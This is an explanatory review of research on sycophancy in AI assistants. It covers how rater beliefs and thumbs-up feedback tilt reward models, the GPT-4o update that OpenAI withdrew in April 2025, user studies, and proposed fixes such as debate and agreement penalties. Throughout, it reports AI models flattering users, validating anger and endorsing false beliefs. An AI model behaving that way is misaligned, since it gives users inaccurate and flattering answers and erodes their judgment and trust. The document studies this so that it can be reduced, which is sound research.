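Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user. A rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may prefer answers that match her own beliefs (self-agreement), which favours a mistaken user only when she shares the mistake.

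If self-agreement is a large part of the tilt, the tilt should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling, and they conjecture that it makes reward models and assistants more sycophantic than labelling by independent raters does.

The pan example shows how large the difference could be. If users believe what they write and rate the answers themselves, everyone who rates an answer to the mistaken claim shares the mistake. The agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward gap is 1.39. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 63% of the time afterward at β = 1, and almost always at β = 5. If strangers rated the same answers and only 20% of them shared the misconception, training would reduce agreement instead.

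For a misconception that 60% of people hold, independent raters would shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.41 but not reverse it. Independent raters therefore help most with unusual mistakes, and they could do harm when the user is right and most people are wrong. If raters favour agreement mainly out of politeness, replacing the user with a stranger may achieve little, because strangers can also favour answers that politely agree with the user.

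The conjecture is untested. Nobody appears to have trained two otherwise identical models, one on labels from users and the other on labels from independent raters, though both kinds of data exist. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which the people who write the prompts also label the answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five independent annotators judged each pair of answers to prompts taken from other people's chatbot conversations.

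Existing comparisons between datasets neither support nor refute the conjecture. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment are both author-coupled, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much stronger preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment's annotators usually wrote their own prompts, so judging other people's views probably doesn't explain the small preference there. But they may have written prompts to suit the project without holding the views in them, and the two datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models. These differences could easily hide an effect of authorship.

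### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma and colleagues had built from standard question-answering benchmarks. In some prompts, the user adds a tentative wrong guess to the question, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

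For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with a slightly higher share for the "Are you sure?" challenges. The share was similar across the three reward models, regardless of size.

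These percentages count every prompt with a positive gap, so a tiny preference for agreement counts as much as a large one. The two instructions may also have changed more than the answer's position. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or less hesitant, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or emotional tone. Some questions have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

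On most prompts, the reward models favoured correction, as the theory predicts if few raters hold the mistaken belief. Raters have no prior attachment to many wrong trivia answers. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred corrections too, even without looking anything up. The prompts also put little pressure on the assistant to agree. Users who add that they are "really not sure" invite correction, and voters on Chatbot Arena slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a user was wrong but open to being corrected.

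Shapira and colleagues found the tilt at similar rates across benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which has questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which has ordinary trivia. This fits less well with self-agreement, because the tilt should be more common on TruthfulQA if raters' own misconceptions caused it. A general habit of rewarding agreement would explain the similar rates more simply. The evidence is weak, though, because the reward models' training data may not have covered either kind of question.

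*One Bias After Another* tested five other reward models with a method that depends less on the style of the answers. The researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the model still scored the correct option highest.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
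|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A reward model that ignored the user would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The user's opinion clearly affects all five models, although a wrong suggestion affects three of the four newer ones much less than the older DeBERTa. Part of DeBERTa's problem may be poor accuracy in general, since it switched away from the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested that answer.

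### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether a reward gap predicts how behaviour changes under pressure. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and a larger N plays the same role as a larger β. The change in agreement is

$$N\, \text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

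where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only an answer's rank matters, not the size of its lead.

If the agreeing answer about the pans always outscores the correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N attempts are corrections. A model that agrees 30% of the time produces four corrections in four attempts with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so selecting the best of four raises agreement to 76%. If the correction always scores higher, agreement falls to 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. In practice, the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the change is more gradual.

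The researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N increased, the model agreed with mistaken users more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

The test is less demanding than it may seem, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. If it scores agreeing answers higher, picking high-scoring answers will nearly always produce more agreement. The result still shows that a gap measured on answers one model wrote to specification can predict how selection affects another model's ordinary answers, which have a different mix of styles.

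Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with its RLHF version, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This comparison is closer to real training, but it covers only one pair of models. The three reward models had favoured correction on most prompts, so counting positive and negative gaps wouldn't have predicted the rise in sycophancy. The RLHF version may have learned from a reward model with different preferences, or agreement may have risen more on some prompts than it fell on others.

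Averages can also hide large changes. Suppose 35% of prompts have a reward gap of +0.41, the other 65% have a gap of −0.41, and the model starts at 30% agreement on all of them. At β = 5, agreement rises to 77% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second, but the overall rate is still about 30%. A benchmark that reported only the overall rate would show no effect of training. Yang and colleagues found that preference training usually changed sycophancy scores very little, but those scores could hide a similar split.

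### Increases without a visible tilt in the labels

Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and treats each prompt separately, so a reward gap can come only from choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. A real model generalizes from one prompt to another, so it can become more sycophantic after training on pairs where neither answer responds to a false belief.

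This seems to have happened in OLMo 3, an open model family. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Most of the increase came from pairs in which different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen answers was compared with the one that wrote the rejected answers, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

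*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) looked for the cause in the answer pairs, using a language model to label the chosen and rejected answers for sycophancy. The labels didn't reveal where the signal was, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The increase can be explained without any misconception by a rater, because the preferred answer in each pair was determined by which model had written it.

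Researchers don't agree on which stage matters most, even for OLMo 3. On Yang and colleagues' test of whether a model abandons correct answers, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points and DPO added 2.2. The largest rise, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, when the model trained on rewards a program could verify. But in the study that found the doubling under DPO, sycophancy was stable in that final stage. The two studies used different questions and challenges, which may explain the disagreement. If Yang and colleagues' result holds more widely, even automatically checked rewards can make a model more likely to give in to a user.

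## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and feedback from live users

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The person rating an answer is usually the one who asked the question, as in author-coupled labelling. The new version flattered and agreed with people so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

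OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

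The problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI lists validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several rewards together, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these rewards shape the model's behaviour. According to the first explanation, OpenAI already used thumbs data to shape its models, so apparently the separate reward, or the weight it carried, was new in April.

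The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it knows about a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

A new reward can have a large effect without outweighing the old one. Suppose that the primary reward scores a correction 0.4 higher than an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.6 higher. The two weights add up to 1, the model agrees 30% of the time before this training, and β is 5. (All these numbers are invented.)

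| Weight on thumbs reward | Combined reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 5% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 41% |

At a weight of 0.3, the combined reward still favours correcting mistaken users, but the model agrees with them about four times as often as it would have without the thumbs data. Users would notice that the model had become more sycophantic.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, or results for a version trained without the thumbs reward. Comparing the update with such a version would show how much of the change came from users' ratings.

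### Why testing didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of signal that had helped to train it. If users give a thumbs-up to unwarranted agreement, a model that agrees more will get both a higher reward in training and a better A/B test result.

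Some expert testers, who tried the model and judged its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off. They had an independent standard in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But their list of things to look for did not explicitly include sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it went with the users.

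Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first explanation, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

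### Surprise, pleasure and other explanations

The incident fits the surprise account in one respect, because a user who rates the reply to her own misconception will probably mistake a correction for an error.

Another possible explanation is that users reward praise because it feels good. A person who shares a mediocre business plan and hears that it is brilliant may tap thumbs-up even if she didn't expect the compliment. Extravagant praise is a positive prediction error, so a rater who disliked surprise as such should prefer a measured compliment. Much of the behaviour OpenAI described was also emotional, and an assistant can validate someone's anger without making any claim that is true or false.

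Separate counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down would help distinguish these explanations. If surprise at corrections drove the change, thumbs-down should cluster on accurate answers that contradicted users. If pleasure drove it, thumbs-up should cluster on praise, including praise for people who had asked for criticism. OpenAI published neither count. It is also possible that users' ratings played only a small part, since the update included changes to memory and data.

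Live feedback also has an advantage over paid rating. A user who asked for a computer program can run it before she rates the answer, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Being able to test an answer helps much more with code than with a question such as whether she was right to shout at her brother.

### How people rate assistants that take their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on questions like the one about the brother. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, though participants didn't know this. Participants then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with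 the forum. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The 2025 preprint of the same title gives the model's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, on seven-point scales.

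| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In both the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, people were also about 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again after it took their side. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a person had written the reply changed how much it affected their judgments of the conflict.

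These results make it plausible that thumbs ratings reward agreement, but they give little evidence about why. Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with condemning ones and left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come as much from disliking blame as from liking support. The researchers also report no measure of how participants expected the assistant to respond. If people mainly reward answers that match their own beliefs, the preference for approval might be strongest for real conflicts, where participants had a view before the chat began. It was smallest there, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because an eight-turn conversation differs from a single written reply in many ways.

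Conversations about politics show more clearly what people think of an assistant that contradicts them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their view, one that questioned it or one without special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

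People preferred the agreeing chatbots. They also regarded them as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds which side to take. Participants were right to see the disagreeing chatbots as one-sided, but they failed to see that the agreeing ones were just as one-sided. This resembles the confusion between surprise and wrongness more closely than a simple preference does, because participants treated disagreement as a fault in the speaker. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called assistants "objective" or "fair" when the assistants had only echoed their views.

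The conversations changed people's opinions slightly. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not reliably make attitudes more extreme.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information by having some chatbots supply facts and others only agree or disagree. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If a thumbs-up mostly records enjoyment, this result supports the pleasure explanation. It doesn't rule out the surprise explanation, since a chatbot can contradict someone's expectations without citing any facts.

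One-sided information also deprives people of useful surprises. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a rule from numerical examples. Random examples that fitted the true rule sometimes surprised people and gave them a chance to discover that their guess was wrong. A sycophantic assistant instead chose examples that fitted the guess. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. A user who becomes surer of a false belief in this way may also be more likely to mark down the next correction, though nobody appears to have tested this.

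### Feeling understood and long-term satisfaction

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant, which Cheng and colleagues' study lacked. This assistant presented several perspectives without taking a side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also gave all their assistants the same instructions about tone, so differences in ratings should come mainly from how the assistants treated the user's views.

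In one of their five studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Those with the agreeing assistant reported 0.54 standard deviations more emotional support and 0.73 more validation of their strengths. Both groups rated the practical information about the same. In another study, 500 people tried unlabeled agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

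These reasons suggest that people enjoy feeling understood and don't simply mistake agreement for accuracy. But Wu's participants readily justified answers they had never chosen, so the reasons people give may not be what influenced them. People may also feel understood partly because they hear what they expected to hear.

The largest study is relevant to OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an assigned assistant every other day or were assigned no assistant. Those with the agreeing assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and increasingly felt that it understood them. They also became less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A developer who asked users after three weeks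 how they liked the assistant would still have rewarded agreement, and would have missed that those users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

Agreeing with people pleases them only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last left its default behaviour unchanged. Two hundred participants discussed a four-day working week, plastics and social media moderation with one of the four resulting assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first assistant 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than the others for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction.

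The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. One explanation is that the default already agreed enough to avoid unpleasant surprises, so more agreement did not help. If people simply enjoy praise, more of it might have raised the ratings, but the default already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for higher ratings. Naveed and Fain also did not separate agreement from warmth of tone. They measured accuracy on other questions, so participants never had to choose between a true answer and an agreeable false one.

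In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that adding sycophancy to an already friendly assistant made it seem less authentic and made people trust it less. This may help explain why a version of GPT-4o that pleased its test users attracted complaints soon after its release. A compliment can seem sincere in a brief trial, but people learn to discount it when they get the same one for every idea.

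### Agreement without a human rater

Assistants can also become more agreeable when nobody rates their answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that preference datasets favor agreement only modestly, ran two further studies without human ratings.

In the first, a language model acted as judge and scored answers against a written rubric. The researchers began with 3,602 values that AI models express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote the rubrics. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that rewarded its opposite.

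The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric. For each prompt the model wrote several answers, and training favoured those the judge scored above their average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubric and 37.89% with a neutral rubric. The difference between the first two, 2.95 percentage points, had grown during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

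No person reacted to any of these answers, so a rater's surprise can't explain the difference. The judge may favor agreement because of human feedback in its own training, but that bias would apply to both rubrics in each pair. The rubrics differed in how they described a good answer. The researchers chose the values to produce this effect, so we can't infer much about ordinary training from its size. With 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it.

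Training an assistant to be warm can have a similar side effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that this training can make models more likely to adopt a user's false belief. To isolate this effect, the researchers asked each question with and without the user's mistaken opinion and counted only the additional errors.

The second study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues involved no training. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify, and sent them to 14 models. In some conditions, the model first received a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long earlier conversation or both.

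| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 |
| Profile, then the science conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile, then a conversation with this user | +3.53 |
| Conversations with this or another user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |

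The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A stranger's profile had almost no effect, so the increase came from the information about the user and not just from a longer prompt. Each model's parameters were the same with and without the profile, so new ratings could not have caused the increase. Earlier human feedback may still have trained the models to tailor their answers to any information they have about a user.

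This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the GPT-4o incident. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. However, the invented profiles were tidier and more relevant to the question than most real memories would be, so 6.97 points probably overestimates the effect in ordinary use.

### How recent models score

Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement on the same messages ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the newest models of late 2026. Several Claude models had rates close to zero, so training an assistant does not inevitably produce a high rate, although the messages were artificial.

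Other tests were less reassuring. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, by default, chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. On questions about popular misconceptions, its final answer was right 60% of the time after a user repeatedly argued for another one. The accuracy-first instructions raised this to 82%, so many of the failures were not due to a lack of knowledge. On questions with no user opinion attached, the model scored about the same with or without these instructions.

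Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models available in 2025 on personal advice, using 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all of them ones where the community had blamed the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. The forum's verdicts are the opinions of the people who post there rather than facts, but the models sided with the writer far more often than those people did.

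Inappropriate agreement also depended on the user's attitude. Averaged across the 14 models, it was highest, at 34.2%, when users treated the matter as settled, and 14.0% when they invited criticism. Judging by the Chatbot Arena votes, users who treat a matter as settled also seem the most likely to reward such agreement.

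## Ways of collecting feedback that depend less on raters' beliefs

As assistants come to know more than their raters, a disagreement between them is more likely to mean that the rater is wrong. This has already happened to experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the agent's answers were correct and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

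These errors were found only because someone rechecked the solutions. A rater who had a few minutes and trusted the answer key would probably have rejected the correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that experts found faulty grading when they re-marked leading physics benchmarks.

Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time and the assistant's accuracy improves from 80% to 99%. By the earlier formula, the share of their disagreements in which the assistant is right rises from 31% to 92%. But the number of true answers the rater doesn't expect hardly changes, because she is wrong on only 10% of questions. That number grows when people ask harder questions. If the rater is right only 60% of the time, a nearly perfect assistant will give her a true answer she doesn't expect on about 40% of questions.

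### Debates judged by people with known beliefs

One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges, in the hope that falsehoods are harder to defend against an opponent. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 people, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks.

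Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The judge then gave a final verdict.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
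|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges it was under 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, so general scepticism about COVID-19 did little to reduce accuracy on these claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome sceptics' false beliefs.

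The judges' first verdicts are more informative because they record what each person thought about the claim itself.

| Judge's first verdict | Adviser argued for | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The truth | 89.6% |
| Right | The falsehood | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The truth | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The falsehood | 18.9% |

Judges whose adviser disagreed with them changed their minds about 60% of the time, and more often when the adviser was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%). Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but their figures suggest that judges more often gave way too easily. The judges' willingness to change their minds is encouraging for corrections, although three rounds of sourced argument give a person far more reason to reconsider than an ordinary chatbot answer does.

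Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Among mainstream judges who started out right, 13% were wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after a single adviser. Among those who started out wrong, about 43% corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after a single adviser. Across both groups, debate corrected only a third of the mistakes that judges made with at least 70% confidence. A rater who is sure that the two cake pans are the same size might therefore still choose the wrong answer after a debate.

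The comparison also depends on how reliable the single adviser is. Judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when the adviser argued for the falsehood. If those rates held, judges would be more accurate with an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time than with a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether to trust the model. Rahman and colleagues measured only the quality of people's verdicts and didn't train a model on them.

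### Changing who rates and which claims they see

Developers can have independent raters, rather than users, judge the answers, as an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues suggests. But this does little about a mistake that most raters share.

Developers can also choose prompts so that users are wrong as often as they are right. This could help even when raters always choose the accurate answer. If users are right in 80% of the prompts, the answer that agrees with the user wins 80% of these raters' comparisons. A reward model that used only agreement to predict their choices would score that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, even though no rater was biased. If users are right in half the prompts, agreement wins half the time, and the reward model has to use something else to predict the raters' choices, such as accuracy.

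Balancing valid and invalid claims works only if raters label the invalid ones correctly. If raters favour the agreeing answer on 60% of the invalid claims and all of the valid ones, that answer again wins 80% of comparisons. Balancing also requires someone to know which claims are valid.

Some evidence for the balancing principle comes from training. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe how Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning a model on artificial examples in which the user's opinion gave no clue to the right answer. The right answers were already known, so this doesn't show that balancing would work with labels from mistaken raters. Mytsyk and colleagues also cite a finding that such fine-tuning tends to damage a model's general abilities.

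### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Another option is to accept the biased labels and correct the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, A(x, y)\, F(x)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the original score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 if that belief is false and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

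$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. With only one answer of each kind, λ is simply the reward gap. In the earlier pan example, subtracting the gap of 0.41 from the agreeing answer's score would hold the model at its original 30% agreement, however hard the training pushed.

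Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among all models that agree no more than the base model does. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from raters about everything else. But it only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic would stay that way.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also suggest a single λ that prevents agreement from rising on average. But the average can stay steady even when agreement rises a lot on some prompts and falls a lot on others. In the earlier example, where agreement rose to 77% on 35% of prompts and fell on the rest, the single penalty would be only about 0.005, and nearly all of that rise would remain.

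The penalty also requires a reliable agreement detector, which could be a language model acting as judge or a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activity. An answer can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the facts that support it. Any detector will make mistakes, and training may lead the assistant to agree in ways the detector misses.

The formula also depends on identifying when the user's belief is false. If developers applied the penalty to every prompt, they would punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such cases account for much of raters' preference for agreement. A system that could reliably recognize false beliefs could reward corrections directly.

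Shapira and colleagues say their correction is still theoretical. They report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal when choosing the best of several finished answers. This best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the assistant could not have learned to evade the agreement detector.

### Working out what the rater believed

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret her feedback accordingly. Shaheen, West and Zhang provide direct evidence that beliefs change feedback in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. They asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into any holes. Some were randomly assigned to read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery near the edges.

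Everyone had the same goal, but those told to expect slippery ground gave feedback that favoured longer routes away from the holes. A system that assumed everyone had the same beliefs about the ground might infer that these people preferred longer routes for their own sake. Changing the kind of feedback would not have solved this problem, because the effect appeared whether participants chose between two routes, redrew a route or placed obstacles to make the elf plan again. Some of the effect remained after the researchers accounted for how dangerous each person thought the edges were, so some participants may have been following the instructions without fully believing them.

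Raters also have beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a skilled driver, but a rater who overestimates the car's skill may favor that road and so train the car to take it and drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. In simulated training, agents usually performed best when the artificial rater's beliefs were closest to what the agent could realistically learn. These results suggest that simply telling raters how capable the system is could improve their feedback.

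In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out how a developer could correct for a rater's false belief after the rater has given feedback. Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. If training had accounted for what they thought they were seeing, the system could have learned that they wanted the ball grasped.

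In their theory, a rater values certain features of behaviour, and her feedback depends on the features she believes are present:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_i b_i v_i, \qquad \text{corrected reward} = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how much she values feature $i$, $b_i$ is how strongly she believes it is present, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is really present. The system calculates the values from the feedback and the beliefs, then applies those values to the facts.

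Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and friendliness and wrongly thinks the two pans are the same size. She gives a friendly false answer 3 points and a friendly true answer 1 point. She believes the false answer is both accurate and friendly and the true one is only friendly, so friendliness must be worth 1 point to her and accuracy 2. Applying these values to the facts gives the true answer 3 points and the false one 1, which reverses her ranking without changing what she values.

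The calculation works only if her feedback separates the two features. If the true answer had also been curt, she would have given it 0 points, and her feedback would show only that accuracy and friendliness are worth 3 points together, so she might care only about friendliness. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about the examples she sees cover enough different combinations of features.

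This method requires accurate information about both the facts and the rater's beliefs, and a mistake about her beliefs could be serious. If she knows the pan sizes and marked an answer down for another reason, a system that treats her as confused will overrule a sound judgment. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to estimate what people believe, but they have not tested the idea.

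### Choosing the answer that is more common than people expect

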